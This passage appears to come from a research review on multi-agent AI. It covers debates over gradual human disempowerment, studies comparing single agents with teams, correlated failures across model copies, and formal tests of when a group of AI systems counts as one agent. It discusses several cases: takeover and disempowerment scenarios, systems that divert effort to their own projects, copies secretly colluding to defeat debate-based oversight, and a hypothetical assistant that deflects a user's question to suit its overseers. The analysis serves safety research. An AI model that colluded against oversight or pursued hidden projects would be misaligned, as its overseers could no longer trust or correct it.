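A and B each gain by dropping their checks, whatever the other does, so both end up with 4 when they could have had 8. Giving each user a loyal assistant does not make the users coordinate. An assistant that is completely loyal to A can foresee this outcome, but it still has to advise A to drop the checks unless it can arrange a deal with B.

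But a deal may not be hard to arrange. If the companies face the same choice repeatedly, each can threaten to drop its checks for good once the other does. A company that breaks the deal then gets 10 once and 4 in every later round, instead of 8 each time. If p is the chance that there will be another round, keeping the deal pays when

8/(1 − p) ≥ 10 + 4p/(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is at least one third. The companies also have to be able to see what the other is doing, and this gets harder as their number grows.

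Carl Shulman, another participant, thought the number would be small. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of more than $40 trillion in 2021, and China more than $14 trillion. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown, spend heavily on safety and still stay ahead. Loyal advisers would warn their leaders that they were about to die along with everyone else, giving them a much stronger incentive to act than they have on climate change. Shulman believed that reasonably good alignment of each system with its user would remove most of the risk. Critch put the chance of a race between cultures ending in human extinction this century at 10% or more, compared with about 3% at most for a takeover by a single power.

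Christiano and Critch disagreed partly about words. Christiano would call Critch's chief executive misaligned because it keeps its board happy in the short term while drifting away from what the board wants. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and thinks small shortfalls can add up. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people valued, and the losses compounded, almost nothing would remain (0.9999^1,000,000 ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴). But a system trying to help would presumably notice and correct the losses, so they need not compound.

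### Advice that people don't want

Christiano's objection also assumes that people will ask for good advice and follow it. In the debate over gradual disempowerment, the researcher Steven Byrnes suggested a "law of conservation of wisdom", under which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people will not make them wise. Someone may want to survive but also want to avoid hard questions about a cherished belief, and a loyal assistant could respect either wish. Even if half the relevant decision-makers let their assistants negotiate a treaty to keep AI under human oversight, the race will continue if the other half think the idea is stupid.

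Kulveit doubts that assistants will be loyal to individuals. Institutions build and deploy most AI, and he expects it to serve their interests. He imagines asking such a system for help. It confirms that society is on a path to disempowerment, but says it can't advise on radical changes to the government because its overseers work for the government, and offers mental health advice instead.

A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) thinks a different kind of alignment, corrigibility, would solve the problem. In the commenter's sense, a corrigible system accepts correction and works as an extension of its user, like prosthetic legs. An assistant that makes decisions for its user is more like bearers carrying that person in a chair. Corrigible systems might keep people able to steer, but nobody has a technical plan for building them.

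### What happens if people own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, wrote the most detailed critique, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He thinks the convincing versions of the argument either rely on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding most of the power. He guesses that well-aligned AI disempowering all humans is ten times less likely than either of those scenarios.

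Davidson agrees that people may stop earning wages, but the income would go to the humans who own the machines. If AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies might push those wages down to the cost of the computers they run on, and governments could tax anything above that. Wealthy humans would still decide which culture sells. It also seems unlikely that national leaders and the heads of AI companies would all lose power without noticing if their own AI systems gave them accurate information.

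Kulveit replied that ownership depends on the state. Courts have to enforce property rights and governments have to collect taxes, so people who live off capital or benefits depend on institutions that don't need them. One of his co-authors added that a pensioner who loses his pension may starve, while a worker who loses her savings can earn more. The co-author also pointed out that most Americans and Canadians had no legal way to invest in OpenAI or Anthropic. A critic answered that such rules would hold back AI systems at least as much as people, so they would mainly benefit well-connected humans. That supports Davidson's prediction of concentrated power.

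Kulveit also argued that people can keep formal power after losing real control. English kings once set customs duties and spent the proceeds. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Another participant objected that kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed, and a revolution removed James II. Later kings gave up power partly because they knew what had happened to other kings, so the history may fit a violent takeover better than a gradual one.

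The same participant thought that ideas had played a part too. French aristocrats read Voltaire, who was hostile to them, because hardly anyone as witty was on their side. AI could let every side produce entertaining work cheaply, so people would not have to put up with culture hostile to them. Kulveit replies to such arguments that culture also shapes what people want. Social media accounts with hardly any money behind them already influence some of the richest people.

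On balance, the case that most people could lose their influence is stronger than the case that everyone could. The claim that humans would go extinct is the hardest to defend, because the people in charge would also need air and water, and a shortage of either would be easy to notice.

### Systems that are neither loyal nor hostile

Davidson tried to construct a better version of the argument himself. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their models. In this scenario, the systems don't seek power, but they aren't fully loyal. Anyone who wants to compete has to use them, even though they divert more than 99% of their effort to worthless projects of their own. People who use them adopt beliefs that justify doing so, for example that AI deserves to succeed humanity, and come to prefer assistants that don't contradict them. Countries can't agree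 to stop because each would have to let a rival's AI inspect its own systems, and they don't trust the AI doing the inspecting.

Davidson found this coherent but unlikely. Millions of AI researchers would have years to improve alignment while it was happening, so he expects systems to become either much more loyal or actively deceptive. He thinks the intermediate state would last only if alignment stays difficult or few people want it solved. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects a persistent trade-off between safety and performance, so people who know how to build an aligned system could still choose a less aligned one because it makes more money. Davidson also warns against treating every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss, since a system better informed and better motivated than people might serve them better than they could serve themselves.

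He suggests leaving much of the work until the problem appears, because a gradual process gives people time to study it and respond, whereas preparations for a sudden takeover can't wait. But a response would depend on votes, incomes and trustworthy information, which the process is expected to erode.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two accounts of how people could gradually lose their influence, including the one by Kulveit and his co-authors, for assuming that AI progress would continue uninterrupted in the meantime. But AI development needs customers, electricity and political stability, and a society in which most people had lost their incomes might provide less of all three. The disruption could then slow AI development, unless the automated part of the economy could already supply itself, as it does in Critch's production web.

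## Which form appears by default: one system or many

Companies arrange AI agents partly according to what works best, so experiments can help settle the first disagreement between the four views. If a single agent did every task better and more cheaply than a team, developers would have little reason to build anything else. If teams continued to outperform single agents as models improved, a single integrated agent would become the less likely form.

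### Reasons to combine work and reasons to divide it

A single agent has everything it has read and done in one place, while agents in a team have to send one another messages, which usually leave something out. As Anchan and Sen explain in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), sceptics of teams appeal to a theorem called the data processing inequality, which holds that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. So an agent that works from another agent's summary can't know more about the task than one that read the original. The argument assumes that the single agent makes full use of everything it reads.

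Training also favours a single agent, because developers can reward it for the finished result and training then adjusts all the steps that led there. When a team of separately trained models fails, the result alone doesn't show which member needs to change. The single agent's advantage would shrink if developers trained a model to direct copies of itself and rewarded it for what the whole team produced. Kimi K2.5's swarms of subagents show that developers already see the ability to direct subagents as a selling point.

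Other factors favor using more than one agent. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and often becomes less reliable well before the window is full. Several agents can work at the same time, and cheaper models can do the easier parts. Differences in permissions and ownership also keep agents separate, as with the bank's agent and the customer's agent described earlier.

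*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between agents that one organisation governs, agents from several organisations that follow agreed rules, and agents that meet on the open internet with no central authority. Only an organisation that governs all the agents can replace them with a single one if that would work better.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers another reason: a team of specialised models can outperform a generalist, as a team of human specialists does. The comparison is weak because a person needs years to become an accountant and more years to become a lawyer, whereas two copies of a general model can take on these roles as soon as someone gives them different instructions.

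### What the comparisons found

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system in which a lead agent plans a search, gives parts of it to subagents that work in parallel, and combines what they find. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal research test. For example, it found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent searched for them one after another and failed.

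But the team also did more work. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) as a chat, and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses almost four times as many as a single agent. On a public test of web research, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic presents this as an argument for teams, because a team can use more tokens than one agent can. But it doesn't show that a team would outperform a single agent if both used the same number of tokens.

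Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to hold the budget constant. They ran 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools and instructions. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, with a program joining their answers without comparing them; agents directed by an orchestrator; agents that debated as equals; and a mix in which an orchestrator directed agents that also had some direct contact with each other. The table shows the relative change in average success rate when two kinds of team replaced the single agent.

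| Task | Single agent's success rate | Separate agents | Team with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | about 0 |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Software repairs | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

Agents that debated as equals did somewhat better than a single agent at web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%), but they too did much worse at planning (−42%). Averaged over all tasks and all four kinds of team, using a team changed performance by −0.3%.

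The tasks that gained from using several agents had independent parts. In the financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while a second read company filings and a third assessed operations. In the Minecraft task, each step depended on the last. A single agent made a wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. The orchestrator assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and only the third agent did anything necessary. Because the token budget was fixed, messages between agents used up tokens they needed for thinking.

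Kim and colleagues also report that once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make results worse. The evidence for this ceiling is suggestive. It correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94% of cases on the software and command-line tasks. However, the corresponding term in their statistical model was no longer significant when they allowed for having only six sets of tasks. The debating agents also improved on a single agent that already completed 63% of its office tasks, which is above the ceiling.

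Research on questions that require combining facts from several documents is consistent with the planning result. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compared single agents with five team designs across three families of models, giving each the same number of tokens for thinking. The single agents matched or beat the teams unless something seriously impaired their use of the context.

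### When a long task makes division worthwhile

That exception may explain much of the disagreement. Anchan and Sen compare two costs. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context fills up, while a team loses information at each handover. Their example is an agent that checks a ledger with one transaction per step. Suppose that each earlier transaction in the context raises the chance of failure on the next one by a small amount a. Over L transactions, the single agent accumulates an extra loss of

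a × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (L − 1)) = a × L(L − 1)/2

A team that uses a new agent for each transaction avoids this loss but needs L − 1 handovers. If each handover costs H, division is worthwhile when

a × L(L − 1)/2 > (L − 1) × H, or L > 2H/a

With the illustrative values a = 0.002 and H = 0.0215, dividing the work starts to outperform a single agent at 22 transactions. A model that handled long contexts twice as well would roughly double that number. If reliability didn't fall with length, a would be zero and the single agent would always do better.

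Anchan and Sen then tested the idea with a small open model, gpt-oss-20b. They measured how quickly it deteriorated and how much it lost at a handover, and predicted that teams whose members each handled five transactions would start to outperform a single agent on ledgers of about 10 transactions. The teams won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within 9 percentage points of the predictions. This is good evidence for the explanation, but it comes from one model and one task, and they didn't test ledgers short enough that the single agent was predicted to win.

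Most tasks in the comparison by Kim and colleagues were probably on the short side of this line. The comparison allowed an average of only 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt, although web pages and files would have added to the context. Anthropic built its research system for searches that can fill a context window of 200,000 tokens.

Dividing a task among several agents can greatly improve a strong model's performance when the task involves enough text. Anchan and Sen cite a test by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which models had to follow investors' transactions through long tables of prices. An expert divided the work by investor and assigned separate agents to extract the figures and do the calculations. This raised GPT-5's score to 96.5, from 57.0 when it voted over several of its own answers, while the total cost rose only from about $478 to $555. The 57.0 was already well above the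 supposed 45% ceiling. The much weaker GPT-4o improved only from 22.1 to 22.6, because its agents failed even on the short pieces. Six automated methods of designing teams gained GPT-5 at most 6.6 points, so a team's success also depends on who divides the task and how.

A single agent can also divide a task. When its context fills up, it can write a summary, delete the rest and continue. This loses information, as a handover between team members does. If the agent that continues has only the summary, calling it the same agent is largely a matter of convention, and for long tasks there is no clear answer to whether the work is done by one system or many.

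### How mistakes spread

Suppose four agents each write one part of a report, and each part has a 10% chance of containing a serious mistake. If a program joins the parts together, the report has a 34% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.9⁴). An orchestrator that catches three quarters of the mistakes would reduce this to about 10%. But it can't catch its own mistakes so easily. If it misunderstands the request, it will give all four agents the wrong instructions and judge their work by the same misunderstanding.

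Kim and colleagues report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately, 7.8-fold when they debated as equals and 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused during a task, not how many more final answers were wrong. On average, the single agent failed 53.4% of its tasks, the separate agents 63.0%, the debating agents 52.3% and the orchestrated teams 53.7%. Separate agents therefore failed about 1.2 times as often as a single one, and the other two arrangements made almost no difference overall. The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because nobody compared their answers or took a vote.

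The kinds of mistakes differed more. Agents that worked separately left out information they needed in 24.1% of cases, compared with 11.2% for debating agents and 8.3% for orchestrated teams, whose orchestrator could fill the gaps. Misunderstandings between agents occurred in 1.8% of cases under an orchestrator and 3.2% among equals. When Kim and colleagues combined an orchestrator with direct contact between the other agents, the figure rose to 12.4%, so the more elaborate organisation was not safer. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports from earlier work that pressure to agree during debate can suppress a correct minority view.

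Many failures of multi-agent systems come from how they are designed. Cemri and colleagues examined seven systems for running teams of agents on more than 200 tasks and identified 14 ways in which they fail. In one breakdown that *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites, about 42% of failures came from the design, such as vague roles or no rule for when to stop. Another 37% came from poor communication between agents, and most of the rest from inadequate checking. In an early version of Anthropic's research system, the lead agent gave its subagents only a vague instruction to research the semiconductor shortage. One studied the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

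### What companies run today

A few companies train the leading general models, and each model runs as a very large number of instances. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, meaning it could complete most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. Anthropic measured this share itself, and said that Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area it measured.

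The 30,000 agents were running at the same time, which does not mean they worked as one team. Coordination overhead becomes large long before a group reaches that size. When Kim and colleagues varied team size from one to nine agents, teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and debating teams using the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. A single agent took 7 turns on average and an orchestrated team took 28, and the study's fitted curve predicts about 157 for a team of ten. Most of the agents at Anthropic are therefore probably working on separate tasks or in small groups.

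Software is also the main use of agents outside the company. It accounts for nearly half of their tool use through Anthropic's public interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Yet in 2025 Anthropic considered most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, because the parts of a program depend on one another. In tests by Kim and colleagues, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent at software repairs. These facts are compatible because a company with a thousand bugs can give each one to a different agent, even if two agents working on the same bug would hinder each other.

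None of the four views describes this arrangement exactly. Those who expect a single agent can point out that the general ability is in one trained model. But the model's instances have separate contexts and tasks, and the reports contain no sign that a single memory or plan connects them all. Those who expect a single agent could reply that the instances might share a goal through their weights, in which case their separate contexts would matter less.

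The patchwork view is right to expect many agents that divide up work, but it expects general ability to come from combining agents that lack it. The agents in Anthropic's research system were general models that took on a role for one search. A patchwork of smaller models can still compete at a given cost. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a team of models with 8 billion weights matched a single agent with 32 billion on a test of practical questions (23.0 each) and beat it on competition mathematics (55.0 against 45.0). The team achieved this only when its orchestrator reasoned before delegating. These small models were also general models.

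A hierarchical account fits instances inside teams inside a company, but this is only weak support for the account, because it would have fitted almost any other arrangement as well. Gradual disempowerment concerns who makes decisions, and it predicts changes such as the rise in work that Claude leads. People still supervise that work, so the figures show delegation but not yet a loss of control.

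### Why it matters that the agents are copies

Thirty thousand instances of one model share the same weights, unlike thirty thousand employees, who have had different upbringings, teachers and jobs. If training gives the model a skill, a false belief, a weakness to a particular trick or an inclination to take shortcuts, every instance has it.

This limits how much copies can correct one another. Suppose each copy answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time, and a majority vote decides. If the errors are independent, three copies are wrong about 10% of the time, and a hundred almost never. Now suppose that on half the questions the copies all succeed or all fail together. In Anchan and Sen's model, the vote can then never be wrong less often than

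0.5 × 20% = 10%

however many copies take part. They assume this correlation and don't measure it, but it fits what Hägele and colleagues found when they averaged several runs of one model.

Correlation also changes how rare behaviour appears. Suppose each of 30,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something harmful on a given day. If the chances are independent, about three agents do it each day. If the behaviour depends entirely on something they all encounter, such as a phrase in their standing instructions, they all do it on one day in 10,000 and none do it on the other days. The average is three a day in both cases, but a test on an ordinary day would miss the correlated behaviour.

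Real copies fall somewhere between these extremes. Hägele and colleagues found that repeated runs of one model became less consistent as they grew longer, so copies that work for hours on different projects may come to behave less alike. Mixing different models would reduce the correlation further but may lower performance. When Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in orchestrated teams for web research, the teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams of only strong models. Debating groups gained 2 points from mixing, mostly because of their stronger members. A company that wants the best results therefore has a reason to use many copies of its best model.

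### What would favour each forecast

If the advantage of teams shrank as models improved, that would support those who expect a single agent. Anchan and Sen predict that better handling of long contexts will widen the range of tasks on which one agent wins. The evidence so far is mixed, since GPT-5 gained far more from an expert's division of labour than GPT-4o did. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes Cemri and colleagues, who doubt that better models alone will fix the failures of teams, though more efficient and reliable handovers would favour teams.

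A fixed test could wrongly suggest that teams of agents no longer help. As models improve, a single agent will eventually succeed at almost everything on the test, leaving a team nothing to add, while people move on to longer tasks where a team may still help. A better test would compare single agents and teams on the hardest tasks of the day, with equal budgets. The evidence for a single agent would be stronger if companies also began to give all their instances one lasting memory and one plan, because that would remove the separation between them.

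The patchwork view would gain support if teams of different specialised models began to outperform teams of copies of the best general model, especially if agents regularly hired other agents that their owners had never chosen. Kim and colleagues' results with mixed teams are early evidence against this, although those teams combined general models of different strengths rather than specialists.

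Teams whose members change are the informative cases for testing the hierarchical view. Suppose someone replaced a team's orchestrator and most of its workers without telling the newcomers its old aim. If one could still predict what the team did next by assuming it had that aim, the team would have a goal of its own.

Critch's account instead predicts that the form should hardly matter. One could test this by comparing companies that rely on single agents with companies that rely on teams of agents, under similar competitive pressure, and measuring how much of the AI's work people still check each year. If checking declined equally fast in both, competition would explain the decline better than the AI's design would.

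## When a group of AI systems counts as one agent

Thousands of instances of one model could be one agent or thousands, depending on what makes a group count as an agent. Philosophers faced this problem with courts, committees and companies long before AI. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it has states that represent the world, states that motivate it, and a capacity to process both. Its members need not share the group's beliefs or desires.

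### Votes that contradict each other

List and Pettit's best-known argument starts from a puzzle about voting. Suppose three AI agents at the accounting software company decide whether to release an update. All three accept the company's rule, which is to release an update if and only if it is secure and customers need it.

| | Is it secure? | Do customers need it? | Release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
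| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent's answers are consistent, the group's majority votes are inconsistent, because most agents say the update is secure and most say customers need it, yet most vote against releasing it. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), List and Pettit compare this with Condorcet's paradox, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They also proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. No procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts any consistent set of opinions from each member, gives all members equal weight, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

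The agents can avoid the contradiction by voting only on whether the update is secure and whether it is needed, then applying the rule to decide on the release. They will then release the update, although two of the three think they shouldn't. Someone who knew only the members' opinions about the release would predict this decision wrongly, but could predict it correctly by treating the group as a single reasoner that believes the update is secure and needed. List and Pettit take such cases as a reason to attribute attitudes to the group itself.

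Critics reply that members can vote strategically. Agent 2 believes that the update is secure but opposes releasing it, so it can vote "no" on security. The update then fails the security vote two to one, so the company doesn't release it. If members often vote this way, their own aims explain the outcome better than any attitude of the group. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* disputes List and Pettit's conclusion. It reports a test that found no gap between the attitudes of groups and those of their members, and concludes that the paradox is relevant to designing institutions but doesn't show that groups have minds.

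Even so, this approach offers an explanation, which Kulveit said he lacked, of why a company might be an agent and a crowd might not. According to *Collective Wisdom*, a central bank's monetary policy committee may qualify because it has an organised way of forming joint judgements, while pedestrians in a town centre do not. An orchestrated hierarchy of AI agents often has such a method too, since its planning files record what the team takes to be true and what it is trying to do. But some groups might coordinate without such records, and a test for group attitudes could miss them.

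### A test based on behaviour

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) look only at what a group does. Like Kulveit, they apply Dennett's test to groups, and they give it a mathematical form. A school of fish avoiding a predator could qualify as a collective agent without a leader or a vote. Their main concern is that several simple AI systems might inadvertently form an agent with goals that none of them has individually.

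Their method has four steps:

1. Describe the group as a causal game, which is a diagram of decisions, events and outcomes with arrows for what affects what. Each variable also has a mechanism that determines its value. In the sprinkler example from MacDermott and colleagues, Mr Jones's mechanism is his watering policy, and the grass's mechanism is the way it responds to water.
2. Identify the agents. A decision-maker is an agent if its policy is always a best response, meaning that it gives the highest expected value of some utility function whatever the other mechanisms are.
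3. Build a simpler model in which the whole group appears as one decision-maker, and specify how outcomes and interventions in the detailed model translate into the simpler one.
4. Intervene in both models and compare the results.

The simpler model is valid if, for every intervention y that has a translation,

translated result of y in the detailed model = result of translated y in the simpler model

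The group counts as a collective agent if the simpler model is valid and its one decision-maker is an agent. It is not enough for the model to match the group's past behaviour, because a group and a single agent could behave identically until someone changed the rewards or the environment.

### A goal that neither part has

Actor-critic systems, a common design for AI that learns from rewards, show how this works. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action with the highest prediction.

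Suppose such a system answers customers who want to cancel their subscriptions. If it apologises, 30% of them stay, and if it offers a discount, 80% do. It receives a reward 90% of the time when a customer stays and 10% of the time when a customer leaves. The critic's most accurate predictions are

apology: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34

discount: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

so the actor offers a discount. If the company swaps the two reward rates because it wants to lose unprofitable customers, the predictions become 0.66 for an apology and 0.26 for a discount, and the actor starts apologising.

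Together the two parts do whatever brings the most reward, but neither is maximising it. The critic tries only to predict accurately and has no preference between the replies. The actor maximises the critic's prediction, so if someone had frozen the critic before the rewards changed, the actor would have kept offering discounts. Jørgensen and colleagues proved that a model with a single reward-maximising agent is a valid simplification of the pair. Earlier researchers had suggested this model without explaining why it was valid.

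The result matters for safety because the actor and critic together have an incentive to influence the state of the world, in this case whether the customer stays, and someone who assessed them separately would miss it. A standard way of reading incentives from such diagrams implies that neither of them has that incentive.

The proof assumes that both parts respond perfectly. A real critic needs time to learn new rewards, and until it does, the pair keeps acting on the old ones. The simpler model also leaves out the critic, so it can't represent what happens when someone freezes the critic. The pair behaves as one agent when the rewards change, but as two when someone tampers with the connection between its parts.

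### Why a shared goal is not enough

Two agents can have the same goal and still fail this test. Suppose two copies of a model each choose a file format. Each copy scores 2 if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. A single agent that controlled both choices would pick the new format for both. But if both copies are using the old format, neither can gain by switching alone, so they may keep using it.

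Jørgensen and colleagues show that if each copy instead assumes the other will adapt to its choice, both choose the new format and the pair counts as a collective agent. So whether the copies amount to one agent depends on how they reason about each other as well as on what they want. This complicates the proposal by Arbel and colleagues to count agents by their goals, under which the two copies could be one agent even while they are stuck with the old format. Copies might predict each other more easily than strangers can, but Jørgensen and colleagues leave that for future work.

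### Countries as agents

Few groups will match a single agent exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measured how closely groups match one under different voting rules. They simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each decide how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or an advocacy campaign might, and calculated how much each country would then pollute.

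Their simpler model contains five countries and no citizens. Each country has the utility function

U = Aq − Bq² − DQ²

where q is its own pollution, Q is the world total, and A, B and D describe what the country wants. Such a country pollutes until a little more would gain it nothing, at

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 examples to predict changes in the countries' utility functions from changes in citizens' preferences. They then compared the network's predictions in 500 new cases with the baseline prediction that pollution would stay the same.

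| Voting rule | How a country decides | Error of the five-agent model | Baseline error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Citizens report their preferences, payments make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 0.062 | 1.254 | −95.0% |
| Median | The middle vote wins | 0.142 | 1.248 | −88.6% |
| Random dictator | One randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | +9.3% |

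The first result was predictable because adding up the citizens' utilities gives a function of the same form as the country's. The five-agent model is therefore exactly right under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. The median result is more informative, because a country voting this way was not guaranteed to resemble an agent of this kind.

Under a random dictator, each decision comes from a consistent individual, but a different individual may make the next one, so no stable set of national preferences predicts the outcomes well. The network may also have failed to find a good translation because it was hard to train, even if one exists. If the result carries over to AI teams, a team would be more like one agent with an orchestrator that weighs all its subagents' reports than it would be under a rule that lets the first subagent to finish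 decide.

### Ruling out a collective agent

A utility function that gives every outcome the same value fits any behaviour, because every action is then a best response. If fitting a utility function were enough, even a rock would count as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour differs between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. This excludes the rock but still allows contrived utility functions fitted to the behaviour afterwards. One still has to check that no simpler description predicts the group's behaviour equally well.

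They also proved that a group cannot be a non-trivial agent in the simpler model under three conditions:

- Every member involved in the group's decision follows a fixed policy, whatever the other mechanisms are.
- The simpler model preserves every distinction in the information on which the group's decision depends.
- The simpler model is valid, and every intervention one could make in it corresponds to one in the detailed model.

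The idea is that if no member ever changes its policy, the group can't change its policy either. The second condition keeps the group from appearing to change its policy when it hasn't. Suppose a support team always replies in the customer's language. If the simpler model leaves out which language customers use, the team will seem to have changed its policy when many French-speaking customers arrive.

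Results like this could eventually help check safety methods that depend on AI systems opposing one another. In AI safety via debate, for example, two systems argue before a judge, and the method could fail if they secretly worked together. But the conditions are hard to apply to language models. A deployed model's weights usually stay the same, so one could describe each copy as following a fixed policy that maps everything it reads to everything it does. The simpler model would then have to preserve every relevant difference in what the copies read, so it would not be much simpler. If one instead treats a copy's response to new information as a change of policy, the first condition fails.

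### Synergy in a guessing game

The causal test requires someone to intervene in the group. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) develops a statistical test that needs only a record of each agent's actions. It checks for synergy, which is information that the agents' actions carry together but no single agent's actions carry alone.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 by flipping a coin, and a light comes on only if their choices differ. Knowing one choice tells an observer nothing about the light, but knowing both settles whether it is on. The one bit of information about the light is entirely synergistic. If both agents instead always made the same choice, and the light came on whenever they chose 1, either choice would be enough and the information would be redundant. In general,

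joint information = redundant + unique to agent 1 + unique to agent 2 + synergistic

An observer can measure how much two agents' actions reveal together and how much each agent's actions reveal alone. These measurements give three equations with four unknowns, so one of the four parts needs a separate definition. Researchers have proposed several definitions, and Riedl and Rosas (2026) conclude in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that none is best for every purpose.

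Riedl tested groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents on a game in which each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50 and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know how many others are playing or what the others guessed. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Suppose the target is 127. If all ten agents guess 12, the total is 120, which is too low, and if they all move to 13, it is 130, which is too high. Agents that always react identically will go back and forth forever. To reach 127, they have to guess different numbers, for instance seven guessing 13 and three guessing 12.

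Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and advice to guess the midpoint of the remaining range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a character, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and were told to consider what the others might guess and adjust to complement them. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the ability to reason about other minds.

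One of Riedl's measures compares how well the group's error predicts its next error with how well the agents' separate guesses predict it:

score = I(group's error; next error) − Σ I(agent's guess; next error)

Here I is the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the group's error reveals 0.8 bits and each of ten guesses reveals 0.05, the score is 0.3, which indicates synergy. If the agents moved together and each guess revealed 0.8 bits, the score would be −7.2, because the formula would subtract the same information ten times. The other main measure estimates the synergy between each pair of agents when their current guesses are used to predict their next ones.

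Riedl compared the results with shuffled versions of the data. On the pairwise measure, 32% of the groups showed significant synergy when tested one at a time. On the measure based on the group's error, only about 3.5% did, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, although tests that pooled the groups were significant in all three conditions. The evidence that some synergy exists across hundreds of games is therefore much better than the evidence that any particular group has it.

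The findings also depend on what one counts as behaviour without coordination. In a check that sorted guesses into three levels instead of two, Riedl first removed steady trends over time. The plain and persona groups then showed pairwise synergy, but the theory-of-mind groups did not. When Riedl instead removed what simple programs would have done by following the feedback independently, only the theory-of-mind groups showed pairwise synergy. Riedl regards the second check as stricter, but someone monitoring a real system would have to decide which to trust without already knowing whether its parts were coordinating.

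Theory-of-mind groups were more stable. They were also the only groups in which the guesses of three agents together reliably predicted the group's next error. The best pair among the three usually predicted it about as well, which suggests that the agents had aligned with a common signal instead of forming a more complex structure. Riedl concludes that the prompt turned a collection of individuals into an integrated group with a shared goal.

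However, groups succeeded about equally often in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with more of both did better. Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need different roles and a common aim. The experiment wasn't designed to show that a group outperforms a single agent. A single agent that chose the total itself could always find the target within nine guesses by halving the range each time.

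Groups of a much weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved the game only 5.5% to 14% of the time, depending on the condition. Their pooled pairwise test for synergy was still highly significant, so a group can show synergy while mostly failing at its task. Riedl warns that synergy does not imply sophisticated thinking and also occurs in simple systems, such as models of contagion.

Synergy is therefore evidence that the parts of a system are connected, but not that the system has a goal. A system can also pursue a goal without showing synergy. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts provide only redundant information. A thousand copies that always acted identically to advance one goal would show no synergy, although we might predict their behaviour perfectly by treating them as one agent. A low synergy score should not reassure us about such copies.

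### What a test of a deployed system would need

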